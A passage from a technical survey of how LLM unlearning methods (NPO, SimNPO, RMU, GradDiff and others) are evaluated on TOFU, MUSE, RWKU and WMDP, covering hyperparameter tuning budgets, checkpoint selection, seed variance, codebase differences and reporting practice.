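| GradDiff with SAGO | 3.9 | 32.1 | Yes |
| NPO | 8.9 | 13.1 | No |
| NPO with PCGrad | 3.0 | 28.4 | Yes |
| NPO with SAGO | 5.4 | 41.7 | Yes |
| SimNPO | 9.0 | 44.9 | Yes |
| SimNPO with PCGrad | 13.3 | 53.5 | No |
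| SimNPO with SAGO | 12.9 | 56.9 | Yes |

The paper says that SAGO strictly dominates earlier results on RWKU, but its own numbers do not support this. SAGO improves retention for all three methods, often by a lot, but ordinary SimNPO and two PCGrad models remain on the Pareto frontier. No SAGO model beats SimNPO on both forgetting and retention.

Each method in this table has only one operating point, so the plot shows a frontier across methods and not the range that each method can reach. For example, Xiao and colleagues' RMU model scores 28.0 percent on the hazardous WMDP biology questions and 50.1 on MMLU. SimNPO with SAGO has a similar WMDP score, 28.2, but a much higher MMLU score, 57.4. However, the released RMU weights for the same base model, Zephyr-7B, scored 31.7 and 57.6 in the WMDP++ comparison above. RMU can therefore keep about as much general knowledge as SAGO if it forgets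 slightly less, though the match is not exact because the two studies' MMLU scores for the original model differ by about a point.

Drawing a frontier for each method takes many runs. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, ran about 2,400 settings for seven methods on eight benchmarks, using roughly 2,000 hours on H100 processors. They summarise each frontier by the area under it, which is 1 if the method reaches the target level of forgetting with no loss of utility. The target is the retrained model's score on TOFU and MUSE, and chance accuracy on WMDP. Their own method, PINT, makes the model's internal representations less informative about the next token of a forget text. PINT averaged 0.95, and none of the other six averaged more than 0.90.

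An area is still a single number, and it gives weight to levels of forgetting that a user may not care about. A developer who needs guessing-level accuracy on WMDP should read the frontier at that level. Frontiers built from many runs also somewhat overstate performance, because they keep the best results, some of which are partly due to luck. A method with more runs has more chances of a lucky result. *Open-MMUnlearning* gives the same warning about its own scores, because it selects checkpoints and reports results on the same data.

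The training data also affect the comparison. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that choosing better forget and retain texts can move the whole frontier outward, so a fair comparison should give every method the same texts. On TOFU, Shkabrii and colleagues found that models unlearned with NPO and UNDIAL scored higher on utility than the original model. Both methods train on retain-set answers that are also part of the utility test, so Shkabrii and colleagues capped utility at 100 percent of the original model's when calculating the area.

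The frontier between forgetting and retained utility can depend as much on how forgetting is measured as on the unlearning method. On MUSE News, Shkabrii and colleagues found that every method reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as the retrained model did. When they instead measured word-for-word reproduction of the articles, PINT matched the retrained model while keeping 91 percent of the original utility, compared with 83 percent for gradient ascent and 68 percent for RMU.

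## Tuning each method fairly

A frontier or a single score represents a method well only if someone has searched the method's settings thoroughly. For example, a 2025 paper by Wang and others ranked RMU below several preference-based methods on TOFU, but Yüce and colleagues found it close to the best after a longer search.

### What the settings do

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. If it is too low, the model barely changes and still answers the forget questions, and if it is too high, the model loses knowledge it should retain or the ability to write fluently. Scaling both loss weights by the same factor does not make up for a bad learning rate, because AdamW's updates depend little on the overall scale of the loss.

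The number of epochs, or passes over the forget set, determines the number of training steps. With batches of 32, ten epochs give at most 20 steps on TOFU's 40-question 1 percent task and about 125 on the 10 percent task. Too few steps leave the knowledge in place and too many damage the model, but the training loss does not show where to stop. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, the training loss kept improving as the model moved further from the original, while the test scores improved at first and then got worse.

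JensUn shows what can happen when settings stay fixed and the task changes. Yüce and colleagues tuned it on the 10 percent task and used the same settings, including ten epochs, on the smaller ones. These are the results with Llama-3.2-1B, where a judge scored the answers and the forget column uses the worst case over paraphrases:

| TOFU task | Forget-set performance removed (%) | Retain-set performance lost (%) |
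|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 33.3 | 29.8 |
| 5 percent | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| 10 percent | 98.0 | 15.3 |

The model kept most of what it should have forgotten on the 1 percent task but lost nearly everything on the 5 percent task. The number of steps cannot fully explain this, since the 5 percent task has fewer steps than the 10 percent task, where the damage was much smaller. Each row is a single run, so chance may also have played a part.

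A retain weight that is too low leaves other knowledge unprotected, and one that is too high prevents forgetting. NPO also has $\beta$ to tune. In the earlier example of a 40-token answer, the gradient weight was about 0.02 with $\beta = 0.1$. It rises to 0.2 with $\beta = 0.05$ and falls to 0.0003 with $\beta = 0.2$. At the low end of this range, NPO can keep changing the model until it collapses, while at the high end it almost stops after modest forgetting. Yüce and colleagues searched $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, and their best values were 0.10 on TOFU and 0.07 on RWKU.

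RMU has two settings specific to it, the layer it disrupts and the constant $c$. If $c$ is very small, the random target vector is close to zero, and training may do little more than shrink the activations. If $c$ is much larger than the activations, the forget loss starts near $c^2$ and far outweighs the retain loss unless the retain weight is also larger. Disrupting a layer near the output leaves most of the earlier processing intact, while disrupting one near the input changes everything computed after it, which may also affect harmless text.

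Some methods need little compute to search for the layer. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) chooses it before training, from the replies that each candidate layer produces. It scores each layer by how similar the replies are to a statement that the model lacks the information, minus their similarity to refusals for unrelated reasons such as danger, and picks the layer with the highest score. LUNAR then trains one linear layer, in practice by ordinary training. A formula could give the best weights directly, with no learning rate or epochs to tune, but it requires inverting a large matrix.

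### Small changes that alter the order

A modest change to one setting can change how methods rank. On RWKU, Yüce and colleagues tried five learning rates per method and scored each model by its ROUGE-L recall on related facts minus its recall on the forget set. GradDiff scored 0.392 at a learning rate of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ and 0.313 at $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$. The best runs of JensUn and SimNPO scored 0.372 and 0.343, so GradDiff ranks above both at the lower rate and below both at the higher one.

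Other methods were less sensitive. The top three scores for ATWU, the group's own method, were 0.512, 0.511 and 0.510, at learning rates that differed by about a third. These figures cover only the best three of five trials, so they understate the spread for every method.

### Settings that do not carry over

A method's best settings can differ greatly between experiments, so an evaluator can't safely save work by tuning it once and reusing the settings. The table shows the best settings from Yüce and colleagues' two main experiments, TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama-3.1-8B and RWKU with Phi-3-Mini. The ratio is the retain weight divided by the forget weight, calculated from their published values. WGA is gradient ascent with each token's loss multiplied by a power of that token's probability, so a token's effect on the update shrinks as it becomes unlikely. SatImp adds a second factor that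 reduces the effect of tokens the model gives a very high probability. DPO here trains the model to refuse.

| Method | Weight ratio, TOFU | Weight ratio, RWKU | Learning rate, TOFU (×10⁻⁶) | Learning rate, RWKU (×10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 6.7 | 6.7 | 19.0 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 0.04 | 23 | 31.2 | 11.8 |
| NPO | 34 | 0.13 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.86 | 0.19 | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| JensUn | 0.96 | 3.9 | 26.6 | 1.5 |
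| WGA | 0.68 | 0.08 | 15.7 | 1.5 |
| SatImp | 0.56 | 0.09 | 19.8 | 4.5 |
| ATWU | 0.17 | 0.20 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| RMU | 1.9 | – | 221 | – |

NPO did best on TOFU with a retain weight 34 times its forget weight, and on RWKU with a forget weight about eight times its retain weight. DPO's best ratio shifted just as far in the opposite direction. GradDiff's best ratio stayed the same, but it needed a learning rate 16 times lower on RWKU. The experiments differ in model, dataset and text format, so they do not show which difference caused the best settings to change. If several settings work about equally well, a short search can also end on any one of them, which would exaggerate the differences.

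Moving to a larger model on the same task required less adjustment. From Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B, the best learning rates for GradDiff, NPO, WGA and SatImp did not change. Those for DPO and SimNPO rose by less than 40 percent, while RMU's rose by a factor of 4.5.

Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about transfer, reporting that a method can need up to seven tuning runs on its first task and another six when the model or dataset changes. In their experiments, Qwen models over-unlearned more than Llama models with the same settings. Old settings were still a useful starting point, because starting from the TOFU settings helped them find good ones for WMDP and MUSE faster than starting from scratch.

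They also set a limit of seven runs on TOFU, though seven runs are not necessarily enough. They tried forget weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for NPO. If the retain weight stayed at 1, the best ratio in the table above corresponds to a forget weight of about 0.03, far below that range.

### Mixing models instead of retraining

UnlearningSoup, the method Yang and colleagues propose, replaces most of the tuning runs with mixtures of existing weights. Its main version, EfficientSoup, has three steps:

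1. Train two unlearned models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with a method's recommended settings and different random seeds. Let $\theta_1$ be the better one.
2. Search the straight line between the original model $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ for the best mixture, narrowing the interval each time as in a binary search.
3. Search the line between that mixture and $\theta_2$ in the same way, and keep the best model found at any point.

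The result is

$$\theta = s(1-t)\,\theta_0 + st\,\theta_1 + (1-s)\,\theta_2,$$

where $t$ and $s$ are the shares found in the two searches, each between 0 and 1. The second step uses the same kind of mixture as Wang and colleagues' calibration, but looks for the best deviation score, computed from extraction strength, instead of a set level of retention.

Yang and colleagues explain why this works by assuming that the test error forms a bowl around an ideal model. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the direction in which unlearning moved the weights and the direction toward the ideal model, with directions that affect the test score counting for more. If unlearning went too far, the best mixture with the original model leaves a fraction $1 - \cos^2\varphi$ of the original model's excess error, which they define from the squared deviation score. This fraction is 19 percent when $\cos\varphi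 = 0.9$ and 91 percent when $\cos\varphi = 0.3$. Mixing can therefore correct an update that went too far, but not one that went in the wrong direction, and it cannot produce forgetting that none of the trained models achieved.

The time saving comes from training two models instead of seven. For GradDiff on Llama-3.2-1B, seven training runs with their evaluations take about 76 minutes, while two runs, eight quick evaluations and one full evaluation take about 24. Yang and colleagues report that selection was 2.4 to 3.3 times faster across their experiments. The saving is smaller on WMDP and MUSE, where they had no quick measure and ran the full evaluation every time. These savings are relative to training six or seven models, so an evaluator who would have trained only one saves nothing.

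Quality also improved, most for GradDiff. On TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama-3.2-3B, the best of the seven tuned GradDiff models had an extraction strength of 0.08 on the forget set and 0.17 on the retain set. EfficientSoup's model did better on both, with 0.02 and 0.75. Part of that gain probably reflects a weak baseline, since Yüce and colleagues' GradDiff model kept a retain-set score of 0.66 without mixing after 50 trials on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

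Mixing did not repair GradDiff's broken text. With mixing, its grade from a language-model judge rose only from 0.05 to 2.15 out of 10, and one mixed GradDiff model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "Author". The judge was also instructed to reward refusals, so a low grade does not always mean gibberish, but here the text was unusable.

A second version, PerformanceSoup, is for evaluators who have already finished a search. It adds the tuned models to a mixture in order from best to worst, gives better models more weight, and drops any that make the mixture worse. This adds less than 2 percent to the compute needed for tuning on TOFU and 4 to 9 percent on WMDP and MUSE.

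### The RMU result

Yüce and colleagues gave every baseline the same two-stage search. The first stage used Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's 10 percent task, with 50 trials per method. The first trial used the settings recommended in the method's original paper, and a Bayesian search then chose each new trial from the earlier results. The search maximised extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set, which takes little computation. The second stage moved the best settings to Llama-3.1-8B and tried five learning rates, from a fifth of the first-stage value to five times it. The optimiser, batch size and number of epochs stayed fixed throughout.

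Only the chosen models went through the full evaluation, in which a language model judged answers to paraphrased questions. Each full evaluation cost about $180 in judge fees, which was too expensive for every trial. In the table, the net score is the first column of numbers minus the second. The win rate compares each model's replies to general instructions with the original model's, and 50 means equal quality.

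| Method | Forget-set performance removed | Retain-set performance lost | Net score | Search score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 0.940 | 58.0 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 0.910 | 11.0 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | 0.956 | 50.5 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 0.917 | 53.5 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.828 | 50.5 |
| WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 62.1 | 0.924 | 60.0 |
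| DPO | 59.5 | 15.0 | 44.5 | 0.547 | 38.5 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 0.798 | 48.5 |
| GradDiff | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 0.742 | 48.0 |

The paper describes RMU as second only to ATWU. RMU is third by net score, behind JensUn as well, but leaving JensUn out is reasonable because its model wrote such repetitive text that its win rate was 11. RMU lost less retained knowledge than any other method and had the best search score of all nine. It was 23 points ahead of SimNPO, the best of the preference-based methods that the earlier comparison had favoured.

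Yüce and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the other researchers' tuning, which varied the loss weights within narrow ranges but didn't vary the learning rate or RMU's layer and constant. The new search gave layer 4 and $c = 4.39$, far from the settings usually reported for WMDP. They also note that RMU was competitive in two studies that did search the learning rate for each method, one by Singh and colleagues and the other by Dorna and colleagues.

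The search may still have underestimated RMU, because the selected settings were at or near the limits of the search ranges and better ones may lie beyond them. The selected layer was 4, the lowest in a range of 4 to 12. The selected learning rate was $48.8 \times 10^{-6}$ in the first stage, where the maximum was $50 \times 10^{-6}$, and $221 \times 10^{-6}$ in the second, where the maximum was about $244 \times 10^{-6}$. RMU changes only a few weight matrices, which may be why it tolerates such a high learning rate.

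ATWU's lead is less certain than the table suggests, because the final numbers come from one run per method. ATWU may also have had more tuning. Its selected TOFU settings are all round numbers, such as a forget weight of 3.00 and a learning rate of $15.0 \times 10^{-6}$, while the baselines have values like 1.16 and 2.14. This suggests that ATWU's developers set at least some of them by hand, and any trials they ran while designing the method would be in addition to the tuning budget the baselines had. The case for RMU doesn't have this tuning problem, because nobody in the group had a stake in it.

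### Whom each budget rule favours

Dorna and colleagues allow 27 trials per method. Giving every method the same number of trials favours those with few settings. The values that Yang and colleagues list for learning rate, forget weight and other settings allow 9 combinations for GradDiff and 81 for SatImp, before counting random seeds. Twenty-seven trials could cover every GradDiff combination three times but only a third of SatImp's. The seven runs that Yang and colleagues allowed could cover most of GradDiff's combinations but less than a tenth of SatImp's. RMU and SimNPO have the same disadvantage as SatImp.

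Giving each method equal computing time favours those with faster training steps. NPO needs probabilities from both the original model and the model in training, and one run on Llama-3.2-1B took Yang and colleagues about twice as long as a GradDiff run. An evaluator could try 57 GradDiff settings in ten hours, but only 29 NPO settings. This rule suits a developer with a fixed amount of computing time, but its result depends on hardware and code. Shen and colleagues argue that LUNAR needs much less compute because it trains only one layer, yet in Yang and colleagues' timings its full tuning took about as long as GradDiff's on the 1B model and only 4 percent less time on Llama-3.1-8B.

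A Bayesian search on a score that is quick to compute reduces the disadvantage of methods with many settings, since it spends fewer trials on unpromising regions. But it favours methods that do well on that score. JensUn scored 0.910 even though the model could no longer write, so a search guided by extraction strength alone may have passed over gentler JensUn settings that would have ranked higher overall. Researchers may also have to overrule the search. On RWKU, Yüce and colleagues rejected SatImp's top trial because the model had forgotten too little, and used the second-best trial instead.

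If all methods share one configuration, the winner may just be the method that the configuration suits best. A learning rate of $20 \times 10^{-6}$ is close to the best TOFU value for GradDiff and SatImp but less than a tenth of RMU's. On RWKU, the same rate would suit SimNPO but be more than ten times too high for GradDiff, JensUn and WGA. LUNAR would fare even worse, since the lowest learning rate that Yang and colleagues tried for it was 50 times the highest they used for other methods. A shared configuration makes more sense for comparing two versions of a method that differ in one part, such as the retain loss. Even then, the same $\lambda$ can affect each version differently, because the two losses have different sizes.

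A new method gets the largest advantage when it is tuned and the baselines run with their published defaults. Those defaults may have been chosen for another model and another kind of forgetting, as RMU's were for WMDP, while the new method is tuned on the task used in the comparison. A win under this rule is best treated as evidence about the tuning until someone repeats the comparison with tuned baselines. The section on older methods discusses how many reported gains remain when the baselines are tuned.

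### Setting and reporting a tuning budget

The procedure below combines the safer parts of these rules. The next section covers which score to tune on and which data to compute it from.

1. Fix the model, forget texts, retain texts, batch size and optimiser for every method. State the number of training steps as well as epochs, so that readers can compare tasks of different sizes.
2. List every setting of every method, including those left at a fixed value. Search learning rates and loss weights on a logarithmic scale, because good values can differ by a factor of ten or more.
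3. Use each method's published settings as its first trial.
4. Choose the number of trials to suit the method with the most settings, and give every method that many. Simple methods gain little from the extra trials, while complex ones lose a lot without them. Yüce and colleagues' 55 trials per method on TOFU are a reasonable guide.
5. If a method's best value lies at the edge of its range, widen the range and continue. Add the same number of trials for the other methods.
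6. Check a few written answers from the leading trials for gibberish and repetition before choosing a winner.
7. If the large model is too expensive to search, search on a small one and then retune at least the learning rate on the large one. For methods that act on one layer, retune the layer too, since models differ in depth. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so layer 4 is at a different relative depth in each.
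8. Count the trials used to develop a new method as part of its budget. If it gets weight mixing or any other step after training, give the baselines the same step.
9. Publish the ranges, the chosen settings, the number of trials, the computing time and any trial rejected by hand. Also give each method's best score after, say, 5, 10, 25 and 50 trials. If the order of the methods is still changing at the end, the budget was too small to rank them.

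## Choosing the checkpoint and reproducing the result

After choosing a method's settings, a researcher still has to decide which checkpoint to report. A difference of two epochs, a different random seed or a different codebase can change whether a model passes a benchmark's test of forgetting.

### No natural stopping point

In ordinary training, a researcher can stop when the loss on held-out examples stops falling. Unlearning has no equivalent signal, because the training loss keeps improving after the test scores have started to get worse. As evidence, Yang and colleagues plot the training loss and the deviation score over slices of weight space that contain the original model and several unlearned ones. With NPO and WGA, models with almost the same training loss can have very different deviation scores.

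These plots show positions in weight space, not successive checkpoints of one run, so they are only indirect evidence about when to stop unlearning. The per-epoch results below show the same pattern more directly. Dorna and colleagues suggest stopping once the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. But a developer with no retrained model for comparison cannot tell when that happens and needs another stopping rule.

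### Selection leakage

Selection leakage occurs when a researcher uses information from the final test, or information that a developer would not have, to decide which model to report. It takes three main forms.

- **Choosing the epoch by the reported test score.** The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five equally good checkpoints had independent measurement errors with standard deviation $s$, the best would score about $1.2s$ above its true value on average. Successive checkpoints share much of their error, so the real bias is smaller, but it grows with the number of checkpoints a method can choose from.
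- **Choosing by a score that needs a retrained model.** TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's privacy leakage both do. A model chosen this way shows what the method could achieve with perfect stopping, which a developer could not reproduce.
- **Choosing differently for one's own method.** Reporting the best epoch of a new method and the last epoch of each baseline gives the new method an advantage that has nothing to do with its loss.

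The first of these is partly defensible. Machine learning normally keeps test data out of tuning because the model must later work on new examples. In unlearning, the developer knows exactly which texts to remove and can keep checking and adjusting the model on them before release. Dorna and colleagues therefore allow tuning on the forget set in TOFU and MUSE. They select on forgetting and utility but never on privacy. This rule favours models that over-unlearn, as the section on combining scores explained.

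The argument is weaker for utility. A developer wants to keep far more knowledge than any test can cover, so the retain questions are a sample. A checkpoint chosen on them may do worse on other questions. The same applies to forgetting on WMDP, whose questions are a sample from a whole field of hazardous knowledge. In both cases, a researcher can choose the checkpoint on half of the questions and report the score on the other half.

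### Best epoch against last epoch

*DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) gives enough per-epoch detail to show how the choice of checkpoint can affect the result. Before any deletion request arrives, its method trains a base model under differential privacy, which limits what the model can reveal about any single training example, for instance by adding noise to the training updates. For each request, the method returns to that base model and fine-tunes it on the retain set alone. The paper compares this method with GradDiff and other baselines on TOFU's 5 percent task with Phi-1.5B, counting a forget quality of at least 0.05 as a pass.

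| Model | Epoch | Forget quality | Model Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 10 | 1.00 | 0.538 |
| GradDiff, best epoch | 3 | 0.194 | 0.365 |
| GradDiff, last epoch | 5 | 0.000000002 | 0.198 |
| DP2Unlearning with noisy updates, last epoch | 5 | 0.988 | 0.512 |

GradDiff passes at epoch 3, where it keeps 67 percent of the original model's utility of 0.541, and fails at epoch 5, where it keeps 37 percent. With batches of 16, the two checkpoints are only about 25 training steps apart.

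The collapse in forget quality exaggerates the change in the model. With 200 forget questions, a p-value of 0.194 corresponds to a gap of about 0.11 between the two cumulative distributions. At epoch 5 the gap was about 0.32, so it had tripled while the p-value fell by a factor of 100 million. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved forget quality to an appendix because it was so sensitive and often so low that it made methods hard to compare. Reporting the gap as well as the p-value would reduce this problem.

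Al Mahmud and colleagues trained every method for the same number of epochs, five for Phi. They chose that number because it was enough for their own method, which trains only on retain data and improves with each epoch. GradDiff gets worse if it runs too long, so using the same number can put it at a disadvantage. Using GradDiff's best epoch would not change the order of the two methods, but the claim that GradDiff fails to forget would no longer hold.

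Choosing the best epoch by forget quality alone would be no better. Maini and colleagues designed the test so that a model with random weights also scores high, since it knows nothing about the invented authors. In Al Mahmud and colleagues' results for TOFU's 1 percent task, Llama-2-7B had a forget quality of 0.77 but a utility of zero after gradient ascent.

### Variation across random seeds

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples. Unlearning experiments have a training seed, which affects the original model, and an unlearning seed, which affects how that model is then changed. Many papers vary only the unlearning seed.

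Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why this can mislead. With $I$ original models and $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the training seed and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to the unlearning seed. Increasing $J$ shrinks only the second term. They estimated both terms for image classifiers, using 75 training seeds and 10 unlearning seeds for each. For UNSIR, one of the methods they tested, the variances in accuracy on a forgotten class averaged 38.6 and 22.9 squared percentage points. Ten unlearning runs from one original model would therefore leave a standard error of 6.4 points. One run from each of ten original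 models would leave 2.5 points.

Which seed causes more variation depends on the method and task. When the target was a subclass, results from the method that retrains on random labels varied much more with the unlearning seed than with the training seed. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that UNSIR needs about 184 original models on average to estimate accuracy on a whole forgotten class to within one percentage point, while the random-label method needs one.

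Their evidence on language models is more limited. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with five seeds, then unlearned 1 percent of TOFU's fictitious authors once from each model, using OpenUnlearning without changes. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the results covered nearly the full possible range of utility and forget quality. With one unlearning run per model, the experiment cannot separate variation due to training from variation due to unlearning. Some of the spread in forget quality is also expected because forget quality is a p-value, which can vary widely even when two models behave alike, but this does not explain the spread in utility.

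Some methods seem to vary much less between runs. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which works on language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, reports results from three unlearning seeds on TOFU. On one model, ROUGE-L was 0.027 ± 0.005 on the forget set and 0.794 ± 0.008 on the retain set. The paper concludes that the results do not depend on a single training draw, but only the unlearning and text-generation seeds changed between runs, so the results could still depend on the original model.

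Stopping later may also increase the variation between runs. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the probabilities of the target text were similar across four runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B during the first few unlearning steps, then steadily diverged.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two methods each have $n$ independent runs and their scores vary with standard deviation $s$. At the usual 95 percent level, the difference between their averages is distinguishable from chance if it exceeds

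$$t\,s\sqrt{2/n},$$

where $t$ comes from the t-distribution with $2n-2$ degrees of freedom. The gap has to be about $2.3s$ with three runs per method, $1.5s$ with five and $0.9s$ with ten. With one run each, it has to be about $2.8s$, and $s$ has to come from some other experiment.

No single threshold works for every comparison, because $s$ varies. If $s$ is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, five runs per method can establish a gap of 0.015. If it is 0.08, as for UNSIR's forget accuracy, the gap has to be about 0.11. In Dorna and colleagues' main ranking, SimNPO leads RMU by 0.01. That lead would be meaningful only if $s$ were below 0.004, so it is best to treat the two methods as tied.

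Running every method from the same set of original models makes the comparison more precise, because the methods can be compared model by model. This is practical on TOFU, where Lanyon and colleagues trained a new Llama-3.2-1B model in about ten minutes, roughly as long as one GradDiff run took in Yang and colleagues' timings. When training and unlearning take equal compute and contribute equally to the variance, one unlearning run per original model is the best use of a fixed amount of compute. For WMDP, nobody can repeat the pretraining, so the results hold only for the released model used.

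More seeds do not make up for too few questions. If two models each answer about half of the questions correctly, chance alone can produce a gap of about 7 percentage points on 400 questions and 22 on 40. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this error, but TOFU's 1 percent task covers only two authors, so its results may be weak evidence about other authors.

Retrained models also vary with their seed, so the difference between two of them is a useful lower limit when measuring how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one. Cho and colleagues took answers written by one retrained model and computed how likely they were under other retrained models and under unlearned ones. The likelihoods differed only slightly among the retrained models but were much lower under the unlearned ones. If an unlearned model is as close to a retrained model as a second retrained model is, any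 further improvement on that measure is noise.

### Differences between codebases

Two groups can run a method with the same name and get different results. Al Mahmud and colleagues used TOFU's public code for their baselines and also reprinted the figures from TOFU's online leaderboard. These are the two sets of results for GradDiff on Phi-1.5B:

| TOFU task | Utility, their run | Utility, leaderboard | Forget quality, their run | Forget quality, leaderboard |
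|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.433 | 0.507 | 0.165 | 0.003 |
| 5 percent | 0.198 | 0.415 | 0.000000002 | 0.00001 |

On the 1 percent task, their run passes the 0.05 threshold and the leaderboard entry fails. On the 5 percent task, both fail, but the leaderboard entry keeps twice as much utility. They used a batch size of 16, half of TOFU's default, so each epoch had twice as many steps, which may explain some of the difference.

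Comparing results across benchmarks was even harder, because each had its own code. Dorna and colleagues found that NPO had one formulation in the TOFU code and another in the MUSE code. RMU was available only for WMDP, and none of the three benchmarks included UNDIAL. Measures differed too, since MUSE had membership inference attacks that TOFU lacked, and only WMDP used a standard library of general capability tests. A method could therefore appear strong on one benchmark because of its implementation or the measures available there.

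OpenUnlearning, which Dorna and colleagues released in March 2025, puts these parts in one codebase. Researchers write a method once, by extending a standard training class, and specify the model, data, method and measures in a configuration file. The preprint lists 9 unlearning algorithms, and the NeurIPS 2025 conference version lists 13. Both list 16 evaluations, three benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP) and more than 450 released checkpoints. The code also includes relearning, quantization and probing as stress tests.

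The checkpoints let other researchers apply a new measure or ranking rule to the same models without retraining them. Shared configurations also specify details that papers often leave out. For example, the Llama-3.2-1B configuration sets the system prompt and the date shown to the model, while the Llama-2-7B configuration uses plain question and answer labels.

Dorna and colleagues also changed the benchmarks. TOFU tests models on the same questions used in training, so they added paraphrased ones. They invented more authors to provide unseen data for the membership inference attacks, and supplied original models based on Llama 3 because users had trouble with the older ones. These changes are improvements, but they mean that TOFU scores from OpenUnlearning are not directly comparable with those from the original paper.

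### What shared code cannot fix

Shared code can spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. Lanyon and colleagues found one in the reference code for selective synaptic dampening (SSD), an image-classifier method that shrinks the parameters most important to the forget set. SSD should square each example's gradient and then average the squares, but the code averaged the gradients within each batch and then squared the average. If two examples in a batch have gradients of 1 and −1, the correct importance is 1, but the code gives 0. The error also made the result depend on which examples shared a batch, so the output of a supposedly deterministic method changed with the seed.

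Correcting the code raised the standard deviation of forget accuracy across training seeds from less than 1 point to about 21 on whole-class forgetting. Lanyon and colleagues kept the old settings, which may not suit the corrected method. After a fix like this, a comparison needs new tuning as well as new runs.

Users of a common implementation also have to run the search themselves. Dorna and colleagues tried RMU only at layers 6, 11 and 16 of Llama-3.2-1B, while the longer search by Yüce and colleagues chose layer 4. The stated budget is also hard to reconstruct, because the paper gives every method 27 trials but its listed settings produce only 20 combinations for GradDiff. For SimNPO, it lists two ranges for $\delta$, one of which probably belongs to another setting.

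Fixing the seed does not guarantee an identical model either, because some GPU operations give slightly different results each time. A shared codebase also has the limits of the benchmarks it uses. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge criticism that popular benchmarks are weak measures of progress, and that the division into a forget set and a retain set needs more scrutiny.

### A reporting checklist

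The tuning record from the previous section covers the search. A reader also needs the following to judge or repeat the result:

- **Models.** Identify the original and retrained models, with their training data and seeds, and release them where this is safe.
- **Code.** Give the exact version, any changes to it, the full forget and retain losses, the prompt format and the numerical precision.
- **Stopping rule.** State it before the final runs and apply it to every method. Say how often the code saved a checkpoint and how many each method could choose from.
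- **Selection score.** Name the measure and the questions used to choose the checkpoint, and say whether it needs a retrained model. Report retention on different questions.
- **Curves.** Plot forgetting and utility at every saved checkpoint, and give the scores at both the chosen one and the last.
- **Seeds.** Choose the stopping point on one set of runs and report results from new ones. Five original models per method is a reasonable minimum on TOFU. *BLADE* (2026) lists its five seeds and gives a mean and standard deviation, which is good practice.
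- **Individual runs.** Show each result, including runs where the model collapsed, because an average can hide a method that works four times out of five.
- **Gaps.** Give a confidence interval for the difference between the leading methods, and call them tied if it includes zero.
- **Outputs.** Publish the models' answers along with the scores, so that others can apply a different measure or judge.

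## Results on hazardous knowledge

Few published comparisons on WMDP report everything on that checklist, so their rankings are best checked against one another. Most rank RMU above methods that lower the probability of the forget texts. The size of its lead depends on tuning and whether the test is multiple-choice or requires written answers.

### The first comparison

Li and colleagues introduced RMU along with the benchmark and compared it on Zephyr-7B with three older methods (LLMU, SCRUB and SSD). Each method had to remove both the biology and the cybersecurity knowledge. Li and colleagues then tested only RMU on two larger models.

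| Model and method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 7.33 | 58.1 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 1.00 | 44.7 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 1.43 | 51.2 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 5.48 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 7.10 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 7.65 | 72.6 |
| RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 7.59 | 70.6 |
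| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 8.30 | 68.2 |
| RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 8.17 | 67.1 |

RMU was the only method that brought accuracy close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and it lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only one point. Li and colleagues also released the unlearned model, the code and the forget texts, so later researchers could include RMU in a comparison without training it. These results and the release largely explain why RMU became the standard method on this benchmark.

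The baselines were weak even though Li and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for LLMU, 36 for SSD and at least 18 for SCRUB. SCRUB and SSD came from image classification, and SCRUB is known to do badly when the forget set lacks most of the relevant training data, as it does here. The comparison did not include GradDiff or NPO.

SCRUB's scores were an early sign of a problem with the test. Its model still answered 51 percent of the MMLU questions correctly, but its written answers scored 1.43 out of 10, close to the lowest possible grade. The multiple-choice score alone would have made the model look only moderately damaged.

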